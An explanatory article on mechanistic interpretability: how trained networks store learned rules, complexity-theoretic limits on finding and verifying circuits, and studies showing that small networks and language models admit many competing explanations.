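# Why the learned rules of large neural networks are hard to extract and verify

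## How a trained network stores what it has learned

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the form of the arithmetic but leave most of the numbers in it open. An automatic procedure called training adjusts those numbers until the outputs come out right on a large collection of examples, so nobody writes the rules that the program follows. Such programs now write text and software, read medical images and predict the shapes of proteins. Yet Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why a given input leads to a certain output.

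Anyone who has a copy of a trained network can see all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every number in the network exactly, can repeat any computation with the same result, and can alter any part as precisely as they like. Biologists don't have that kind of access to a cell. Even with this access, researchers lack a shorter account of what all the numbers do together. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for one.

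### Neurons, layers and weights

The basic part of a network is the neuron, also called a hidden unit. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own fixed number, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is relu (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged: relu(z) = max(0, z). The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

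The weights are the numbers, including the constants, that stay the same from one input to the next once training is over. The activations change with every input, so whatever the network has learned is in the weights.

Here is a complete network with two inputs and two neurons:

- h1 = relu(x1 + x2)
- h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2×h2

Let each input be either 1 ("on") or 0 ("off"). There are four cases.

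| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is on, a function called XOR. It is a standard teaching example, and Kang's *L2 deep feedforward networks* shows students that linear models always fail on it. Without the bend, the output would be a×x1 + b×x2 + c for some a, b and c. The outputs in the first and last rows would then add up to the same total as the outputs in the middle two, but XOR needs those totals to be 0 and 2 respectively.

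With the bend, eight numbers are enough, and the rule can be read directly from them. Neuron h1 equals the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is zero unless both are on. The output is h1, minus 2 if both inputs are on, so it is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

Training finds those numbers by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Suppose seven are already right and the last weight is −1.5 instead of −2. With both inputs on, the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, when it should be 0. Since h2 is 1 in this case, lowering the weight by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, so the training procedure lowers the weight a little. With only one input on, h2 is 0, so the weight doesn't affect the output and the procedure doesn't change it. Many such small adjustments bring the weight to about −2. In a real network the procedure, gradient descent, calculates which way to adjust every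 weight at once. It uses only examples and errors, not the phrase "exactly one input is on".

A language model is a much larger network trained on snippets of text to predict what comes next. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, its weights start out random, and training adjusts them slightly after each of trillions of predictions. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop produces a whole answer, or a long series of actions by an AI agent, one token at a time. Any randomness comes from the draw, because the network's own arithmetic is deterministic.

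### What changes with billions of weights

The largest language models have trillions of weights. A computer can list them all, but the method that worked on the small network also required knowing what x1 and x2 meant. A neuron deep inside a large network adds up the activations of thousands of other neurons, and somebody would first have to work out what those activations stand for.

The number of cases can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A relu neuron either outputs zero or passes its sum along, and once we know which neurons are doing which, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum. The small network has three such cases: both neurons at zero, only h1 active, or both active. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, though many may never occur.

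The learned rules also don't have to resemble human ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites image models that recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Quanta Magazine reports that language models sometimes follow different procedures for slight variations of one task, and that some contain several separate groups of components that do the same job. It also reports that when researchers switch a part off, other parts sometimes take over its function, so removing a component without any visible effect doesn't show that the component was idle.

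A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, in one neuron or in a pattern across several. In the small network, h2 represents the feature "both inputs are on". A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts that together carry out some behaviour. As Sharkey and colleagues recount, researchers found that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would represent one feature.

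One proposed reason is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. For example, two neurons whose activations may be negative can store three features. Feature A sets the pair of activations to (1, 0), feature B to (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C to (−0.5, −0.87). These pairs point in three directions 120 degrees apart. To measure how strongly A is present, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by A's two numbers, adds the products and applies relu. The result is 1 when A alone is present. When B or C alone is present, the sum is −0.5, which relu turns into 0. The two neurons can therefore store all three features without error, as long as only one is present at a time. If A and B are present together, the activations add to (0.5, 0.87), and both features read 0.5, half of what they should. The scheme therefore works well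 when features are rarely present together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, since the first neuron here responds to all three features.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo such overlaps. It rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training rewards it for rebuilding the activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. In the example, it would have to discover the three arrows from pairs of numbers alone. Researchers still dispute whether large networks store their features in superposition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers must posit both to explain what they observe.

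Anyone who proposes an explanation then has to check it against the network. An explanation is *locally faithful* if it matches the network on the inputs tested, and *globally faithful* if it matches on all inputs. The formula x1 + x2 − 2×x1×x2 is locally faithful on the four on-off inputs, where both it and the small network give 0, 1, 1 and 0. It is not globally faithful, because when both inputs are 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 and the network gives 1.

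Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish explanations that only reproduce a network's outputs from explanations whose intermediate steps match the network's own. The formula fails this second standard too, because the network never multiplies x1 by x2. The second standard is the one that matters for predicting what the network will do on untried inputs, but even a very small network can have competing explanations that pass the same checks.

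### Extracting a rule, verifying a property, calculating a probability

When people say they want to "understand" a network, they often mean one of three things, and the small network is simple enough to understand in all three ways.

Extracting a rule means finding a short description of how the network gets from input to output. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps, which are taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. For the small network, the extracted rule was "count the inputs that are on, and subtract 2 if both are".

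Verifying a property means proving that a statement holds for every input in a stated set. For example, we can prove that this network's output never exceeds 1 for any two numbers x1 and x2. The output depends only on their sum, s = x1 + x2. If s is below 0, both neurons and the output are 0. If s is between 0 and 1, the output equals s. If s is above 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is less than 1. These cases cover every possible input, so the output never exceeds 1.

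Calculating the probability of an outcome requires knowing how often each input occurs, which is not stored in the weights. Suppose the two inputs are independent. If each is on 10% of the time, the network outputs 1 with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If each is on half the time, the same network outputs 1 with probability 0.5.

Answering one of these questions need not answer the others. Many networks never output more than 1, so proving that bound does not reveal the rule. Someone who ran the network ten thousand times and saw a 1 in 18% of the runs would have a good estimate of the probability, but might still have no idea of the rule or of what happens when an input is 0.5. Even the complete rule may not settle the other two questions. For example, anyone can read a logical formula in a few hundred on-off variables, such as "(a or b or not c) and (b or not d or e) and ...", and apply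 it to a given setting of the variables. But it may still be hard to tell whether any setting makes the formula true, or what share of the settings do.

### How hard is hard?

Computer scientists have studied those two questions for half a century, and most of what they can say about the limits of analysing networks comes from this work. With n variables there are 2^n settings to try. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that fast methods can solve, and the class NP contains the problems whose solutions are fast to check. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) illustrate the difference with a Sudoku, which can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check.

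A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding a setting of the variables that makes a formula true is NP-hard, even when each bracket holds only three variables, a version called 3-SAT. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists, which would mean that P and NP differ, but nobody has published a proof. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96%.

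*#P-hard* (read "sharp-P-hard") is the corresponding term for counting. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions to any problem in NP. Counting solutions is at least as hard as determining whether one exists, since a count above zero shows that one does. The term matters here because computing an exact probability often amounts to counting. If every setting of the n variables is equally likely, the probability that the formula is true is the number of settings that make it true, divided by 2^n.

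Computing the permanent, a sum of products taken from a square table of numbers, is a well-known #P-hard problem. The permanent is the determinant from school algebra with every minus sign in its formula changed to a plus. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no method built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent fast, which settled a conjecture from 1979. Gil (2026) explains in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* that a method that works on the individual bits of the numbers might still do so. P versus NP is still open, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* confirmed on December 3.

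A problem can be NP-hard without needing exponential time, though many people use "NP-hard" to mean that it does. The claim that 3-SAT needs exponential time was a separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and it is false. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) sets out the background. A 1985 method cut the work for n variables from 2^n steps to roughly 1.62^n, which is still exponential. For 100 variables, that means about 10^21 steps instead of 10^30. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published methods whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. The method in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions.

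None of this makes any real formula easier to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before OpenAI's method beats trying every setting of the variables. Even the better of the method's two versions gives no advantage on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

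Hardness results of this kind concern the *worst case*. They imply that, if P and NP differ, no fast method handles every input correctly, but they do not establish how hard a typical input, or any particular one, is. Cook notes that one can often do better than exhaustive search on a particular problem. Lance Fortnow, who wrote a book about P versus NP, goes further in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), arguing that AI and other advances have already delivered most of the practical benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. But those codes depend on problems, such as factoring large numbers into primes, that people find hard even on ordinary, randomly chosen inputs. A worst-case theorem alone therefore cannot establish whether a particular network, produced by a particular training process, is easy to analyze or hard in the way those codes are hard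 to break.

### Kinds of evidence

Theorems about hardness are only part of the evidence on what people can learn about real networks. A mathematical proof can rule out a fast method that works for every network, usually by assuming that P and NP differ. A proof can also show that a property of one network holds for every input in a stated set, which testing cannot do when the set is too large to check in full.

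In controlled experiments, researchers train a network on a rule they chose, so they can check the rule that a method extracts against the one they chose. Most of these networks are small, and a method that works on them may not work on large ones.

Researchers have no independent record of the rules a large model has learned, so they test an explanation by changing the model's activations or weights and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A successful test shows that the explanation captures something real about the behaviour under study, but it does not show how much else is happening in the network.

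A system's record in testing and use shows how often it failed under the conditions it met, without anyone having to examine its internals. For failures too rare to have occurred yet, the record can at best give an upper limit on their rate, and that limit holds only while the conditions stay the same.

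## What complexity theory proves about finding circuits

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) proved that some basic circuit-finding tasks are infeasible to solve, even approximately. The paper disputed the view, held by many psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers, that networks offer a shortcut to scientific theories and safer AI because researchers can read and alter every number in them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) then defined a longer list of tasks and worked out how hard each one is. Most were NP-hard or worse, and a few were easy.

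Their theorems concern multilayer perceptrons, which consist of layers of relu neurons like the two-neuron XOR network above. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results also matter to anyone who searches a language model for circuits neuron by neuron.

### Turning "find the circuit" into an exact problem

People looking for the circuit behind a behaviour usually want a small set of neurons that can produce the behaviour alone. A *sufficient circuit* is a set of neurons that still gives the network's output after we delete all the other neurons. The whole network is also a sufficient circuit but explains nothing, so the problem needs a size limit. Given a network, an input and a number u, the task is to find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons, or to report that none exists.

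The local version of the problem requires the circuit to match the network only on given inputs, while the global version requires it to match on every possible input. In the XOR network, h2 is zero when only one input is on, so h1 alone gives the correct output of 1. When both inputs are on, h1 alone gives 2, but the network gives 0. So h1 is a sufficient circuit for some inputs but not for all.

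The obvious way to find a circuit is to try every subset of the neurons. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 subsets, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10^64 years.

A proof that circuit finding is hard must show that a fast method for it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. The huge number of candidate circuits isn't enough to prove this, because some problems with a huge number of candidates are easy. For example, there are exponentially many ways to link a set of towns by cable, but a simple method quickly finds the cheapest.

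### Why a fast circuit finder would solve a hard problem

One such problem is finding a clique. We have a list of people and know which pairs are acquainted, and we want a group of k people who all know each other. This is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues' proof turns any such list into a network with four layers:

- one input neuron, which is on
- one neuron for each person, which copies the input neuron
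- one neuron for each acquainted pair, which outputs 1 only if both people's neurons output 1
- one output neuron, which turns on only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are on, since that is the number of pairs in a group of k

Suppose k is 3, so the output neuron needs three active pair neurons, and we want a sufficient circuit with at most eight neurons. The input and output neurons leave room for six others. At least three must be pair neurons, and a pair neuron works only if the circuit also contains both of its people. Two people make only one pair, so the circuit needs at least three people. It therefore contains exactly three people and three pairs, so the three people all know each other. Conversely, any three people who all know each other give an eight-neuron circuit.

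A simple search is enough to find a clique of three, but the same construction works for cliques of any size k. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding circuits would therefore also find large cliques in polynomial time, which would mean that P = NP.

The constructed network has only one input neuron, and its connection weights are all 0 or 1, so restricting the search to shallow networks with small weights doesn't make the problem easy.

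Finding circuits is still hard even if we look only for small ones. A 300-neuron network has about 1.4 × 10^18 sets of ten neurons, and a network ten times larger has more than ten billion times as many. We would like a method whose running time grows steeply only with the size of the circuit, and slowly with the size of the network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such method exists if FPT ≠ W[1], a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, is true.

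A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Finding a sufficient circuit for one input is NP-complete. It belongs to NP because we can check a proposed circuit by running it once. Checking a circuit on every input is much more work, since a network with n on-off input units has 2^n possible inputs. Finding a circuit that is sufficient for every input is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p"), which contains questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs match?" Most researchers believe this class is strictly harder than NP.

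Accepting a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't help in general. If P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. The percentage result doesn't by itself rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest.

Adolfi and colleagues also studied how hard it is to count sufficient circuits. If there are many, a rough search has a good chance of finding one. But counting the circuits below a given size that are sufficient for one input is #P-complete, so researchers can't generally find out in advance how likely such a search is to succeed.

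The table gives the results for the main tasks. coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems in which a "no" answer can be checked quickly.

| Task | On given inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the sufficient circuits of limited size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a few neurons whose deletion changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
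| Find a few neurons whose activations, copied over from another input, also carry over that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decide whether deleting any k neurons from a chosen set leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | fast | open |
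| Find neurons that respond to a given concept | fast | open |

### What stays easy, and what it leaves out

Finding neurons that respond to a concept is easy because we only have to record and compare activations. For dogs, we run the network on pictures with and without them, and list the neurons whose activations are above a threshold on every picture with a dog and below it on every picture without one. We can also switch those neurons off to see whether the network's behaviour changes. But the list holds only for the pictures we supplied, and a polysemantic neuron on it may also respond to something that appears in neither set.

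A quasi-minimal circuit is a compromise between a sufficient circuit and a minimal one. A sufficient circuit is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is also sufficient, so every neuron in it is needed. It is *quasi-minimal* if we know at least one neuron in it whose removal makes it insufficient, while the others may or may not be needed.

We can find a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search. Suppose we delete the 300 neurons one by one, in any order. The whole network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some point deleting a single neuron must turn a working circuit into a failing one. To find such a point, we test the circuit with half of the neurons deleted. If it works, we search the later half of the sequence, and otherwise the earlier half. We keep halving until we reach a working circuit that fails when the next neuron is deleted, which makes it quasi-minimal. This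 takes about nine tests for 300 neurons.

An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how much the compromise can cost. Their toy network has two on-off inputs and six components. Component v1 copies x2, v2 and v3 both copy x1, v4 and v5 both compute the XOR of the two inputs, and v6 is always 0. The output is on when an odd number of components are on. The duplicates cancel, so the network as a whole just copies x2. We can describe it with at least four different circuits:

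- {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} is quasi-minimal, because it fails without v1.
- {v1, v2, v3} fails if we remove any one component, but still works if we remove v2 and v3 together.
- {v2, v4} is minimal, because neither component works alone.
- {v1} is the smallest.

Anyone given the five-component circuit would think that x1 affects the output. The three-component circuit would pass even a test that removes components one at a time to see whether each matters.

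Many existing tools work in roughly this way. For example, an automated method published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023 goes through a network's components and removes each one whose loss changes the behaviour only a little. The method is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why such tools give interesting results on some tasks, yet often return circuits with unnecessary parts, and why their results vary a lot from task to task.

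### Circuits that pass their tests and then fail

Researchers have repeatedly found circuits that match a network on the test data but diverge from it on other inputs, which they call interpretability illusions. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ partly explains these illusions. Fast methods use only the inputs they are given, but finding a circuit guaranteed to match the network on every input belongs to a harder class of problem.

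A more ordinary explanation for any single failure is that a finite test set missed a case, as it would have for h1 if nobody had tried switching both inputs on. The theorem implies that researchers can't expect a cleverer general-purpose search to fix this.

Hadad and colleagues compared two ways of searching for circuits in small image-recognition networks. Both removed one component at a time. One search checked each removal on sampled images. The other used a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network, to check the removal on every image within a small distance of the samples. On handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits from the sampling search produced outputs close to the network's on all of those nearby images. Across the four datasets, the figure ranged from 9.5% to 46.5%. The verified circuits all passed because their search required it.

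The verified circuits were only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13 for the digits, but each took ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. The verification also covers only images within a small distance, which are far fewer than all possible images.

The circuit a method finds can also depend on the wording of the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which a standard method returned markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when the prompts were paraphrased.

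### Explaining a decision by its inputs

Many people want a decision explained by its inputs rather than by the network's neurons. Someone who was refused a loan, for example, wants to know which facts about them led to the refusal. A *sufficient reason* is a set of input features whose values settle the decision, whatever values the other features take. If the network would refuse anyone with this applicant's income and debts, at any age and in any job, then income and debts are a sufficient reason. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features that we could change to flip the decision.

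Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, showed that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks and NP-hard even for decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to interpret. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is easy for decision trees but NP-hard for neural networks. Adolfi and colleagues later proved that finding small sufficient reasons is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

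In 2024 Bassan, Amir and Katz asked which features are enough to determine all of a model's decisions, rather than a single decision. There is exactly one minimal set, and it contains every feature that ever affects a decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) points out that this set often includes nearly all the features, so it isn't very informative.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) describes a digit classifier that divides an image into sixteen blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out inputs, eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. On all 4^16 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, fifteen were necessary. Most of those inputs look nothing like a digit, so whether the four extra blocks matter depends on what people will feed into the classifier. Simas could find the number needed for all inputs without trying each one because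 the classifier is a decision tree, whose branches divide the inputs into a manageable number of regions. For a general circuit, checking whether even one input variable can be dropped is coNP-complete.

Bassan and colleagues put all these kinds of explanation into one framework. For sufficient reasons, they fix some features, draw the others at random, and ask how likely the decision is to stay the same. The aim is to find a small set of features for which this probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%.

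For a single decision, fixing one more feature can lower this probability. Suppose a model has two on-off inputs, x1 and x2, each independently on half the time, and outputs 0 only when x1 is on and x2 is off. When both are on, the output is 1. With nothing fixed, a random input gives that same output 75% of the time. Fixing x1 as on lowers this to 50%, and fixing x2 as on too raises it to 100%. A search that adds or removes one feature at a time can therefore get stuck.

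Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers the average over all decisions. In the same example, the average is 62.5% with nothing fixed, 75% with either input fixed and 100% with both. If we compute it over a fixed dataset, a simple search that drops one feature at a time quickly reaches a minimal set, even for a neural network. But finding a minimal set for a single decision remains NP-hard.

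This looks like the reverse of the result for circuits, where the global problem is harder, because "global" means different things in the two results. Adolfi and colleagues require a match on every possible input, while Bassan and colleagues require a good average over a dataset, so a set of features that averages 95% might be useless for one applicant in twenty.

### Are trained networks hard cases?

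All the hardness results above concern the worst case. The clique network was built to contain a hard problem, not trained. Trained networks may have some structure that makes their circuits easy to find.

NP-complete problems are also often manageable in practice. Finding a circuit for one input is NP-complete, so we can translate it into the question of whether a logical formula can be true and use existing solvers for such formulas. Adolfi and colleagues recommend this approach. The same translation is not available for the global version unless the two classes turn out to be equal.

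Hadad and colleagues looked for *blocking sets*, which are small groups of components such that any circuit lacking the whole group fails. Every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so the size of the smallest selection that does this is a lower limit on the size of the circuit. Finding that selection is itself NP-complete, but a standard solver found it. In some runs, the circuit from the simple one-at-a-time search matched this limit, which proves that no smaller one existed.

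These networks were small, and for some of them the researchers treated whole image filters, rather than neurons, as the components. This greatly reduces the number of possible subsets, since 30 components have only about a billion. It also makes the explanation coarser, because it leaves the workings of each filter unexplained. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

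There is also some evidence that circuits in trained networks have a common structure. *MechRL* (2026) describes a program that was trained to find circuits for twelve behaviours and then found circuits for new behaviours without a fresh search. This would not be possible if each search were a random hard instance of the problem. However, the program was rewarded for circuits that reproduced the behaviour under test, which is a much weaker requirement than finding the smallest circuit or one that matches the network on every input.

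Adolfi and colleagues anticipated the objection. They reply that so little is known about the circuits of real networks that it makes sense to ask first what can be solved without assuming anything about them. They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far suggests they don't, since existing tools often return circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. This evidence is weak, because poor results could also mean that the tools are not very good yet.

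Their reply also discusses redundancy. If a network does the same job in many places, a search will find a sufficient circuit more easily, but there will also be more rival circuits, which may make it harder to say which one is the explanation.

Under standard conjectures, one of their theorems rules out fast methods that fail on only a small number of cases. This doesn't answer the objection, because the theorem counts failures among all possible networks. Trained networks could be a tiny share of these and could all be easy cases.

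Experiments could settle more of this than further worst-case proofs could. Researchers could take trained networks of increasing size, run exact solvers on the one-input problem, and record how the running time grows. If it grew slowly for trained networks but rose steeply for constructed ones of the same size, training would be producing easy cases. Researchers could then try to identify the property responsible and prove that it makes the search fast. If the running time rose steeply for trained networks too, that would support Adolfi and colleagues, though only for the solvers tried. Showing that typical trained networks are hard for every method would require proving a claim about the networks that training produces, similar to the assumptions about randomly chosen numbers that cryptography relies on.

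## Tests of whether a network has one correct explanation

Even a computer with enough time to check every circuit in a network might find several that match the network equally well but describe different procedures. An explanation is *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that fits the evidence. For example, if all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, we can't identify either of them, however accurately we measure the total.

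Even the two-neuron XOR network has two explanations that fit the same neurons: "count the inputs that are on, and subtract 2 if both are" and "either input, but not both."

### Counting the explanations of very small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let them list candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They asked which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network uses to compute XOR, and which neurons implement each gate.

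One way to search for an explanation, called "where then what", is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fit each neuron's activations. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are. This neuron is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", but an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5. The possible readings multiply from neuron to neuron, although later gates must be consistent with earlier ones. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

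Part of that total comes from describing neurons only as logic gates. The neuron in the example counts its inputs, so "count" could replace both OR and AND. But allowing more kinds of description wouldn't reduce the number of circuits.

In the other kind of search, "what then where", we start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate results. One algorithm for XOR is "(A or B), and not (A and B)". Suppose we think a group of neurons holds "A or B". We run the network with both inputs off and record the group's activations. Then we run it with only A on, but overwrite the group with the recorded activations. In the algorithm, "A or B" is now false, so the output should switch from 1 to 0. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. An algorithm's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps whose result it predicts correctly.

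Méloux and colleagues tested this algorithm and a rival, "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", and both scored 100%. Counting both algorithms, there were 159 ways to assign the steps to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

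These networks had more neurons than their tasks required, which leaves room for competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. Language models use the same weights for a huge number of tasks, so they might have fewer competing explanations.

### Rival circuits in language models

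Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found different circuits for the same task in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In this standard task, the model reads a sentence such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a coin to" and should continue with "Ana". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Each circuit alone picked the right name every time. The researchers also found a working circuit with just three connections, and the search still found good circuits when any one of the three was excluded.

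When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit's connections from GPT-2 and kept all the others, the model picked the right name only 46% of the time, even though almost all of the second circuit was still there. The second circuit can do the task alone, but it doesn't take over in the full network when the first is missing, so the two circuits aren't spare copies of one mechanism.

Different circuits for the same task may also be samples of a single mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as following "A B C D ... A B C" with D. Circuits found with rare tokens had different connections from those found with common tokens, and even repeated searches on the same kind of token gave different results. But circuits found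 with one kind of token also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared across most conditions was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests told the rules apart. They may have found a shared core because, unlike Chen and colleagues, they didn't penalise overlap. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its rival circuits were not interchangeable in function, so researchers can't assume that such circuits always implement the same mechanism.

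The results also depend on how finely the network is divided into parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits extracted from individual examples. Circuits made of large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, reused the same parts within a task but also overlapped heavily with circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to the task but changed from one example to the next.

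Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group of 12 neurons. For example, the answer to one question was "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. Overwriting 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the film's main character switched the answer to "Simba". Across three models, overwriting all 12 neurons in a group switched the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, overwriting either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to switch it. The same neurons had a much weaker effect on other questions.

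### When the map does the computing

In a large network, an intermediate result may be spread over many neurons. To test whether the network implements an algorithm, researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, which recodes the activations into separate variables. They swap the value of one variable, convert the variables back into activations, and let the network finish its computation. According to *causal abstraction*, the theory behind this test, an algorithm is a correct higher-level description of a network if, under some map, interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

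A flexible map can produce a match that reveals little about the network. In an example adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), the algorithm has four on-off inputs. The left check tests whether the first two are equal, the right check tests whether the last two are equal, and the algorithm outputs 1 if both checks give the same result.

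Suppose a network has two internal values: D1, the left check, and D2, the final answer, which the network computes from all four inputs in a single step. The network outputs D2 and never computes the right check. But the last two inputs are equal exactly when D1 and D2 match, so we can recode (D1, D2) as (D1, "D1 and D2 match") and label the new variable "right check".

Suppose the left check is 1 and the right check is 0, so D1 = 1 and D2 = 0. We swap in a left check of 0 and keep the right check at 0. D1 becomes 0, so the map must change D2 to 1 to keep the two from matching. The output is then 1, as the algorithm predicts when both checks are 0. The network passes the test even though the map, not the network, computed the new answer.

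Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is a general problem. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
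- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, the map can recover the network's input from its activations, and therefore the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, it can set the activations so that the rest of the network produces the output the algorithm gives.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps between an algorithm for the name task and Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

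The test becomes somewhat informative again if the map is restricted, usually to *linear* maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations. A linear map couldn't have made the algorithm in the hand-worked example fit, because "D1 and D2 match" is XOR with its outputs reversed, and no weighted sum computes that. In the experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task.

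But this restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and researchers have found some variables that are stored nonlinearly. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues assigned each of an algorithm's steps to its own group of neurons, with no recoding beforehand, and still found 159 perfect placements.

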